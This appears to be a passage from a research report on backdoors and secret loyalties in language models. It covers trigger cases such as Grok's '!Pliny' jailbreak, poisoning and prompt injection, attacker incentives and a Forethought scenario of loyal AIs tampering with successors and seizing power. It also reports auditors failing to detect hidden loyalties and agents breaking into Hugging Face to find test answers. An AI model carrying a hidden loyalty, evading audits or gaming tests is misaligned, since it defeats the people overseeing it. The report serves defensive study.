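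Later evaluations mostly tested for other things. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, which is the right way to study them. It measured the model's abilities, resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks, and refusals. None of the public hijacking attacks it tried succeeded, but it did not search for hidden triggers. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) covered capability and cost. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project with the UK's AI Security Institute, covered the model's hacking ability and whether its safeguards prevented hacking.

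These evaluations are therefore neither proof that the models are clean nor official evidence of backdoors, though a reader who saw only the phrase "security shortcomings" might mistake them for such evidence. Government agencies may have run other tests that they have not published.

In one evaluation, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The language of the question works somewhat like a backdoor trigger, but the behaviour is consistent with public Chinese content rules, and a tester can reveal it by asking the same question in two languages.

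### Grok's trigger word and its owner's opinions

Two disputed cases unrelated to China involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, people reported that typing "!Pliny" was enough to make it drop its restrictions. Pliny the Liberator is a well-known jailbreaker who posts prompts on the social network X. The security company Lakera thought the most likely cause was that Grok's training data contained many of those posts, so the model had learned to associate the name with unrestricted answers.

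If that is right, public posts can create something like a trigger in a commercial model, as researchers have done in experiments with poisoned web text. The case still would not be a proven backdoor. Pliny published jailbreaks for people to use, and there is no evidence that these posts were an attempt to train Grok. The person who types the word also knows what it does, so nobody is deceiving the user.

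It is also unclear whether the behaviour was in Grok's weights, because Grok can search the web and X while it answers. In a similar incident, Pliny placed a key phrase in a public code repository, and the phrase led the Chinese model Qwen to produce obscene song lyrics. Some observers called this poisoned training data, but Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks told The Stack that Qwen had found the repository through its search tool, which makes the incident an indirect prompt injection. He added that it could become data poisoning if a later model were trained on the same repository.

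The original reports that "!Pliny" jailbroke Grok 4 were screenshots and anecdotes, with no attack success rate and no comparison with other words. Researchers could test whether the model had learned the trigger or found it through search by turning search off and sending a few hundred restricted requests with "!Pliny", with another jailbreaker's name and with a made-up name. If only "!Pliny" worked, the model must have learned it.

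The other Grok case concerns its owner, Elon Musk. Lawfare's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* pairs the two companies' models in its title. Also in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt and thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

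xAI gave a similar account. Asked what it thinks, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, and so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the system prompt to stop it. This is a plausible result of ordinary training, since people who speak for a company usually do follow its owner. It is also what an owner who wanted a loyal chatbot might produce and then deny. The open searches count against a hidden plan, because anyone could watch them happen.

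An outsider could test xAI's explanation by stating in the model's system prompt that a different company, with a different owner, had made it. If the model then looked up the new owner's opinions, it would be applying a general idea about owners. If it kept searching for Musk's, that would be a reason to examine its training more closely. A model that hid such a preference would have a secret loyalty, which is more a concern for future systems than for this one.

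In May 2025 xAI also said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In this case the company acknowledged deliberate tampering that reached the public, but the change was to the prompt, so xAI could reverse it without retraining the model.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with model training. It later sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, for eight million yuan (about $1.1 million). This case has the clearest accusation of intent, and it involves the kind of insider who could plant a backdoor.

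ByteDance accused an intern of disrupting a research team's training runs, not of teaching a model hidden behaviour. Rumours on Chinese social media described failed runs on 8,000 processors and losses of many millions of dollars. The company called these claims seriously exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large models, which would mean that no outside user ran a tampered model.

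ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage, so its statement is not conclusive. Records of the changed training code would show what the intern altered, and comparing the affected models with clean retrained copies could show whether anything unusual remained. The case does establish that a large developer believed one of its staff had deliberately interfered with training, so it is relevant to the question of insider access, even though it does not qualify as a backdoor case.

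### The Pravda network

The experiments on propaganda as poison did not settle whether real propaganda has changed chatbots that people use. The debate is mostly about the Pravda network, a group of around 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in many languages. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspect they are meant mainly for the programs that collect text for AI models.

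NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in August 2025. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. The references appeared mostly in answers about obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

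Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, one of which imitated a person trying to spread it. That approach tests how well a chatbot resists misuse but overstates what an ordinary user would see. Questions on little-covered subjects also make the network's articles more likely to turn up, because a search engine may find nothing better.

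Neither study shows that the propaganda entered any model's weights. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, it has usually found the page through a web search, and it would stop doing so if its search tool excluded the site. Asking the same questions with search turned off would help to separate the effects of search from those of training, as would comparing models trained before and after the network grew. The intention to spread propaganda is plain enough, but even a clear effect on the weights would be a general bias with no trigger, and so not a backdoor.

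### Why weights rarely prove intent

Training makes a model's behaviour depend on particular words. *The Language of Security* (2026) tested ordinary open-weight models, including Microsoft's Phi-4, and found that the wording of a prompt and the position of particular phrases changed how often the models wrote insecure code. But in *SecDrift* (2026), naming the customer's line of business had no consistent effect, though the sample was too small to rule out a slight one. So a difference like the one CrowdStrike measured is unusual enough to investigate, but it does not indicate sabotage.

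The logic can be written as odds:

odds of planting after seeing the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour | planted) / P(behaviour | ordinary training).

Some backdoors would practically prove intent, but others never could. To take invented numbers, suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 100 that someone planted a backdoor. If the model writes insecure code after the word "Tibet", and sabotage is twice as likely as ordinary political training to produce that behaviour, the odds rise only to 1 to 50. If a nonsense phrase instead makes the model download a script from an unknown address, and sabotage is a million times more likely than ordinary training to produce that, the odds become 10,000 to 1.

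Inspecting a model's internals does not settle whether someone tampered with it deliberately. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models' internal workings and found a feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government. Such a feature can explain how a model produces an answer, but it could come from an instruction to censor, from training on censored text, or from copying another model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found slightly stronger evidence in models' behaviour. Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen Square however mild the phrasing, whereas Phi-4 refused more as the phrasing became more extreme. Refusal that depends only on the subject looks like a policy, which is evidence of deliberate censorship but not of tampering to produce insecure code.

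Training data would be better evidence than weights, but it might not be decisive either. Security expert Bruce Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. In another experiment, they used 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none identified him, yet the model took on his persona. A developer could cause something similar by accident or use such data on purpose, and an investigator reading the examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

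The same researchers made what they call inductive backdoors, in which the model works out both the trigger and the behaviour from examples that contain neither, so searching the training data for the trigger would find nothing. Microsoft's scanner would probably also have trouble detecting them, since it looks for memorised triggers.

Proof that somebody planted a backdoor would not show who did it. The developer, a contractor, a stranger whose web page was in the training data and a volunteer who compressed the file could all leave the same behaviour in the weights. If the file matched the developer's digital signature, investigators could rule out the volunteer but none of the others. To identify the person, they would usually need evidence from outside the model, such as access logs, internal messages, a confession or a traceable server address.

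Crude attacks are therefore more likely than subtle ones to meet the standard for a proven case. An attacker who makes a model call a particular server leaves evidence that could hold up in court, but making the model write slightly worse code for a particular customer leaves a pattern much like the one in DeepSeek-R1, for which the attacker could offer the same innocent explanation.

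## Evidence about attackers' access and motives

Judging whether anyone is likely to plant a backdoor also requires evidence from outside the model about how many people can access its weights or training data, and whether a backdoor would serve them better than the attacks they already use.

### What practitioners say about access

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry and asked what a third party could see or change. Outsiders had no access to the training data according to 71.6% of respondents, while 6.6% said anyone could access it. For the model itself, the figures were 75.5% and 7.7%. A textbook backdoor attack requires the attacker to alter the training data and later send the finished model an input that contains the trigger. Only 4.7% of respondents,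 about 13 people, described a system that let outsiders do both.

That figure leaves out some easier routes. Among respondents whose own training data was closed, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where a stranger could have altered it first. And 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models that came from someone else, so an attacker who backdoored one of those models wouldn't need to alter the respondents' data. Sending the trigger has also become easier since the survey. A coding agent reads web pages, files and error messages, so an attacker can place a trigger there without an account on the system.

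Grosse and colleagues mainly criticize researchers for assuming that attackers have too much access. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. That was the least common situation in the survey, because practitioners tended to take either a lot of their data from public sources or none. Grosse and colleagues still concluded that all six attacks they studied, including poisoning, backdoors and model theft, were possible against some real systems.

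The criticism fits older image experiments better than recent work on language models. Souly and colleagues poisoned only 0.00016% of their largest model's training text, so the share of data an attacker controls may matter less than it seemed to in 2023. Needing so little poisoned data still doesn't help an attacker against the 30.3% of respondents who used no public data.

The survey ran from April to July 2023, when few companies used AI agents, and it left out people who only worked with products such as ChatGPT. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. LiteLLM's developers, for example, tightened their release process after the attack of March 2026. That summer they would presumably have said that a stranger could no longer publish their package, but the second attack, in October, showed that a stranger still could.

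### What real attackers have done so far

Apruzzese and colleagues made a related complaint in the title of a 2023 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". A gradient shows how to change an input to shift a model's answer as much as possible, and many published attacks depend on computing one. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had computed a gradient. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, and adds that a real attacker can't see inside such a system or send it test inputs.

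These papers are about fooling a model that nobody has tampered with. Their point that attackers have little reason to use a difficult method when a simple one works also applies to backdoors. Their point about access applies less well, because anyone can download an open-weight model and read all its weights. Fine-tuning a backdoor into one involves gradients, but free training software computes them automatically.

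Catalogues of attacks need careful reading because they mix crimes with research. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains one called ATLAS. EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, describes it as containing 57 "real-world case studies". But MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) says its new cases came from either real attacks or realistic exercises in which people attacked a system to test it.

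ATLAS labels each case as an incident or an exercise. Its older entries on changing what a model learns include two incidents: users taught Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay to post abuse, and someone uploaded altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service whose data security companies use to train malware detectors. Neither attack involved a trigger. The entries that come closer to a supply-chain backdoor, such as PoisonGPT and the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues bought, are exercises. The total of 57 therefore doesn't show how often criminals or spies tamper with weights. It also doesn't include every attack, because researchers want to publish their exercises but victims often prefer not to disclose attacks.

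Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from hidden changes, claim that such attacks "are already happening in the wild". Their example is the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, who they say backdoored DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. In a similar case involving Qwen, a security researcher concluded that the model had found Pliny's text with its search tool. The DeepSeek result is weak evidence that Pliny changed the model's weights unless someone reproduces it with search turned off.

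### A backdoor compared with the alternatives

Someone who wants to harm or spy on a company that uses AI has several options:

| Method | Cost | Reliability | Control over the victim | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Low | High until the owner cancels them | Whatever the account can do | Moderate, because logins leave records but look like the owner's |
| Code payload | Low to moderate | High, because code runs the same way each time | Possibly the whole machine | High, because scanners look for it and victims often notice symptoms |
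| Prompt injection | Very low | Varies widely between models | Whatever the agent may do, usually for one task | Moderate, because the instructions are readable text |
| Weight backdoor | Low to build, possibly high to get adopted | About 50% to nearly 100% in the stronger experiments | Whatever the agent may do, each time the trigger appears | Low until the trigger appears, then depends on what the agent does |

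Prompt injection is the closest comparison to a backdoor, because both turn the victim's own agent against them. Injection needs no access to the model, but when Boisvert and colleagues poisoned their agents' fine-tuning data, the agents obeyed the same hidden instructions far more often than before. If developers make models better at resisting injection, a backdoor becomes more valuable to an attacker who can plant one.

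Attackers can also combine these options. An intruder might use stolen credentials to replace a model file with a backdoored one, and the backdoor might then fetch a code payload.

An attacker choosing among them would roughly compare

(gain per day × days until discovery) − cost − P(caught) × penalty.

This adds time and punishment to the earlier estimate of an attacker's expected gain, and the result differs for a thief, a spy and an employee.

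#### A criminal

A thief who wants passwords or computing power makes most of the money early. The March 2026 malware in LiteLLM was downloaded more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. The Mir2k models had 1,946 downloads about four days after the account appeared, or roughly 490 a day. At that rate, a backdoored model would need about eight months to match the LiteLLM malware's downloads, and its users would still have to run it in an agent and supply the trigger.

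Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of likely attackers because they think tampering with a model pays little compared with ransomware, data theft or stealing the model itself. The best exception they find is an attacker who biases a model towards certain shares and buys them before investors follow its advice. They doubt this would work, because nobody can predict how far the model would influence trading, and regulators watch for unusual trades.

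Their reasoning covers only the most advanced models and may already be too narrow. Fogel and colleagues made a shopping agent steal card details by tampering with its chat template. A backdoor in the weights could in principle do the same, which would let thieves profit directly from an agent that handles payments. Better scanning for code payloads could also push criminals towards weight backdoors.

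#### A state intelligence service

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. A spy agency can wait, and it may value a long period without discovery more than a quick result. The main constraint on states is the risk that investigators will trace the attack to them, which could bring sanctions or retaliation. States also have a limited supply of software flaws that defenders don't know about, and may not want to use one on a lesser target.

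*AI Integrity* opens with a fictional case set in late 2028, when coding agents write about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese operatives break into an AI developer, study how it filters training data, and publish poisoned code that will pass the filters. The agent trained on this code adds subtle flaws only when it recognises American software, and rarely enough that the number of flaws looks normal. A refined version of the backdoor needs two triggers at once, such as signs of American code and a particular company's name, so that it stays dormant during the developer's tests.

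This approach appeals to the operatives because they compromise one model instead of thousands of separate programs. But an agency interested in one ministry gains little from flaws in every American bank, and each flaw is another chance for someone to notice a pattern or for a rival state to exploit it. A narrow trigger reduces that risk. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger is the nearest experimental equivalent, since it responded to one company's name without the attacker having to send anything.

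The fictional operatives also have lasting access to the developer's internal systems before they poison anything. A real agency in that position could steal the model or perhaps read what customers type into it, and might prefer either to planting a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne don't compare these options. Their scenario makes a backdoor plausible as part of a larger operation, but doesn't show that it would be the agency's first choice.

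#### An insider at an AI developer

Employees already have the access that other attackers must first gain. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attack, because a motivated one has a good chance of success but faces prosecution if caught. They worry about junior engineers, who handle training data and weights directly, and about executives, who can often override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need. They add that no court seems to have tested how American computer-crime law applies to an employee who subverts a model using access the employer granted.

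The employee could instead copy and sell secrets, or wreck training runs, as ByteDance accused its intern of doing. A backdoor suits someone who wants influence that outlasts their job. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning the data used in later stages of training the most promising way to plant one, and suspect that companies check this data less strictly than text from the web. He et al. took almost the opposite view, that close supervision makes this data hard to poison. Neither team had measurements from inside the leading companies.

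Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to weights a lower priority because they expect developers to notice them. Deleting weights leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's loss jump above that of saved copies. They are right about crude changes like these, but Lazarus altered seven neurons and hardly affected ordinary predictions, so a developer would probably have to compare the model exactly with a trusted copy to notice the change.

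Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, argues that replacing a deployed model with a tampered one could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. The note's author suspects that leading AI companies cannot yet reliably prevent such a replacement. This is an informed guess that only the companies could confirm.

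### Three precedents from ordinary software

Most of the known attacks on AI packages came from people in a hurry, but three older cases show that some attackers will spend years on a hidden weakness.

XZ Utils is a compression package that most Linux systems include. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful fixes to the volunteer who maintained it. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the volunteer was too slow and should share control. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases. A release in February 2024 contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about a month later while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer. Most Linux users were still on older versions without the backdoor.

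The SolarWinds attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system SolarWinds used to build its popular network-monitoring program. From March 2020, customers received correctly signed updates containing a backdoor. Up to 18,000 organisations installed one, but the attackers carried out further intrusions at only a small fraction of them, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The malware stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. The security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools.

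Dual_EC was a random number generator that NIST, the US standards agency, approved in 2006. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict. The standard specified two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points that can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of s·Q, then replaces s with the horizontal coordinate of s·P. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d·Q. That person can work out s·Q from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities, and then calculate

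d · (s·Q) = s · (d·Q) = s·P.

This gives the next secret number, and so every later output. Nobody else can feasibly find d. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the danger in 2007 but could not show that anyone had d. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had engineered the weakness. NIST dropped the generator the following year.

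Dual_EC is the closest case to a weight backdoor. Anyone could read the standard, just as anyone can read an open-weight model's weights, but reading either does not reveal whether someone holds a secret key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' second construction similarly replaces truly random numbers with ones that only look random. Experts knew for years that Dual_EC could have a backdoor, but could not prove that anyone intended it. With XZ Utils, by contrast, other programmers read the malicious code and worked out its purpose within days of Freund's report.

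The XZ Utils and SolarWinds attacks resemble attacks on the model supply chain more than attacks on the model itself. The volunteers who compress models for Hugging Face hold a position of trust much like Jia Tan's at XZ Utils, and a patient attacker could earn it by publishing good copies for a year or two. The SolarWinds updates carried valid signatures because the attackers had altered the software before the company signed it, much as with LiteLLM's malicious release in October 2026.

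The comparison is weaker on reliability, because Jia Tan's backdoor responded only to the holder of a secret key, while most experimental backdoors in language models are less exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a fragment of the trigger was sometimes enough to activate one. An agency that wants exclusive use of a weakness would dislike that. Even Dual_EC did not stay exclusive. In 2015, the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers then showed that someone had changed the product's value of Q, apparently to gain the same power.

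Developers also replace their leading models far more often than companies replace firewalls and Linux servers. Companies keep those for years, so a backdoor that took two years to prepare can stay useful for a long time. An attacker who edits one model's weights may have to start again with the next model, unless its developer builds on the old one. Poisoned web pages could stay effective for longer, because a developer may collect them again for each new model.

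All three cases are evidence that attackers don't always choose the quickest method. But all three were discovered, so we can't tell from them how many similar efforts failed or remain hidden. In each case, the attackers chose ordinary software or cryptography, which they understood well and could rely on.

### Secret loyalties

Some researchers worry less about present attacks than about what a hidden allegiance could do in a far more capable system. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed tendency, deliberately put into a model, to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, which could be a state, a company or an executive.

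Secret loyalties differ in when they activate and what they make a model do. A loyalty may activate only after a password or another signal, or the model may look for opportunities in every conversation. The model may take one action fixed in advance, or choose whatever it judges would help the principal most. The backdoors in most experiments are narrow in both respects. Lazarus, for example, makes a model write one command after one kind of error message. A model with the broadest kind of loyalty would work more like a human double agent, with no fixed trigger for a scanner to find.

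Forethought describes how such a model could lead to catastrophe:

1. AI systems take over nearly all the research at a leading developer.
2. A secretly loyal model tampers with the training of its successors, so they share the loyalty.
3. In time, all of the company's systems have it, including some that are far more capable than people.
4. Those systems seize power for the principal.

In a second version, the loyalty activates only with a password. An insider puts the password in the company's code or in a system prompt, and the models that read it pass it to other models. In a third, the password only removes a model's refusals, and the insider then uses that model to plant a loyalty in a later model. Forethought considers the third version much less worrying but possibly much harder to defend against, because it requires only an ordinary backdoor.

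#### What current models cannot yet do

The people who make this argument expect the danger to be greatest in the future. Forethought wrote in January 2026 that poisoning could be truly catastrophic only "when AI is much more capable than today", which it takes to mean systems that match human experts in AI research. Banerjee and Aarne write that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme for an attacker, though models may gain these abilities soon. Kwon and colleagues say that researchers have built models with narrow loyalties, but nobody knows whether current methods could produce broad ones.

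These statements came before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted with considerable autonomy. The agents were looking for test answers, and nobody has suggested that they were serving a hidden principal. The break-in makes it harder to argue that models can't act effectively on their own, but it doesn't show that anyone could give them a lasting loyalty.

The best evidence so far is an experiment by Lamerton and Roger, which Kwon and colleagues summarise. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models, and who had a realistic amount of help, failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly about a loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew its general form.

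This conflicts with Forethought's guess, four months earlier, that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. The two may be about different kinds of loyalty. An auditor has many chances to catch a model that always acts for its principal, while Lamerton and Roger's models acted for theirs only in certain situations. A narrow loyalty may therefore be easier to hide, but it is also less capable of causing the catastrophe Forethought describes.

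The conference version of the agenda, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, also cites a deployed model, apparently Grok 4, that consulted a particular person's views before answering some political questions. Kwon and colleagues use the case to show what a loyalty might look like, "whether deliberate or not", and it supports no stronger claim.

### Whether defenders have the advantage

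In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (May 2026), Banerjee sets three conditions for the threat to become real. The attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and used in the right places, to do serious harm. He thinks the first condition is met or nearly met, and the third will follow once AI can automate AI research. He is least certain about whether the model can hide its loyalty.

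Banerjee expects attackers to wait for that automation. A loyal model that could not influence its successors would soon be obsolete, and the attacker would have to risk discovery again with each new model. If he is right, the lack of any known secret loyalty today is to be expected and provides little reassurance about the future. For the same reason, the record of past attacks is not evidence for or against his forecast.

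An attacker who plants a loyalty nine months into a year-long training run has to make it survive the remaining three months, so Banerjee thinks the model would also need to learn to resist correction. Hu and colleagues showed that a link between a file path and a fixed command can survive a lot of clean training, but nobody has shown this for a broad goal.

Despite this, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended. His essay gives five reasons of varying strength.

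Defenders can plant loyalties in their own models and study the traces they leave. Microsoft's researchers developed their scanner in much this way. But the traces may depend on how the loyalty was planted, so a defender who uses a different method from the attacker's could miss the real attack. Banerjee himself says only that the approach might work.

Banerjee also expects attackers to have an AI system do the technical work, which would leave their instructions in its chat logs. Companies could monitor those logs without having to understand everything the AI does. But he worries most about senior executives, who he says can bypass monitoring. The monitor itself may also be compromised. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier, a model that screens other models' inputs and outputs.

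Another advantage is that one attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading company, so models from different developers could check one another's work. But Banerjee himself thinks one company will probably pull so far ahead that no other model can check its systems. Models from different companies also aren't fully independent. CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1's pattern of insecure code in a Llama model trained on R1's answers, so a loyalty might spread between companies in a similar way.

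Defenders may need to catch each attacker only once. A company can dismiss an employee who planted a loyalty in a model and then retrain the model with more confidence, whereas misalignment could return because nobody removed its cause. Dismissing the right person requires proof of who did it, which investigators can rarely get from the weights alone. Banerjee also concedes that removing the attacker works less well against states, since investigators can't easily prosecute a foreign agency or keep it out of a network.

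Only a limited number of people or governments are plausible principals. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority ones, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training at the leading companies. An auditor can test for loyalty to each by name, which is much easier than searching through every possible trigger. But if a test wrongly indicated loyalty 1% of the time, checking 25 principals would produce at least one false alarm in about 22% of clean models, and checking 2,000 would produce an average of about 20 false alarms per clean model.

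Banerjee compares the threat with misalignment, which may be extremely hard to prevent, so it could be easier to handle than misalignment and still be serious. He is not confident that leading companies have the monitoring, logging and security his argument relies on.

A Forethought note describes three levels of defence against attackers. At the strongest level, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model, audits each model after training, and keeps a record of all training data that nobody can secretly alter. The middle level lacks the record. The weakest has only the audits, and the note's author suspects that leading companies were at this level in January 2026. The note suggests giving about 5% of further machine-learning research to the weakest level, because better detection doesn't help if someone can replace a model after it has passed the audit.
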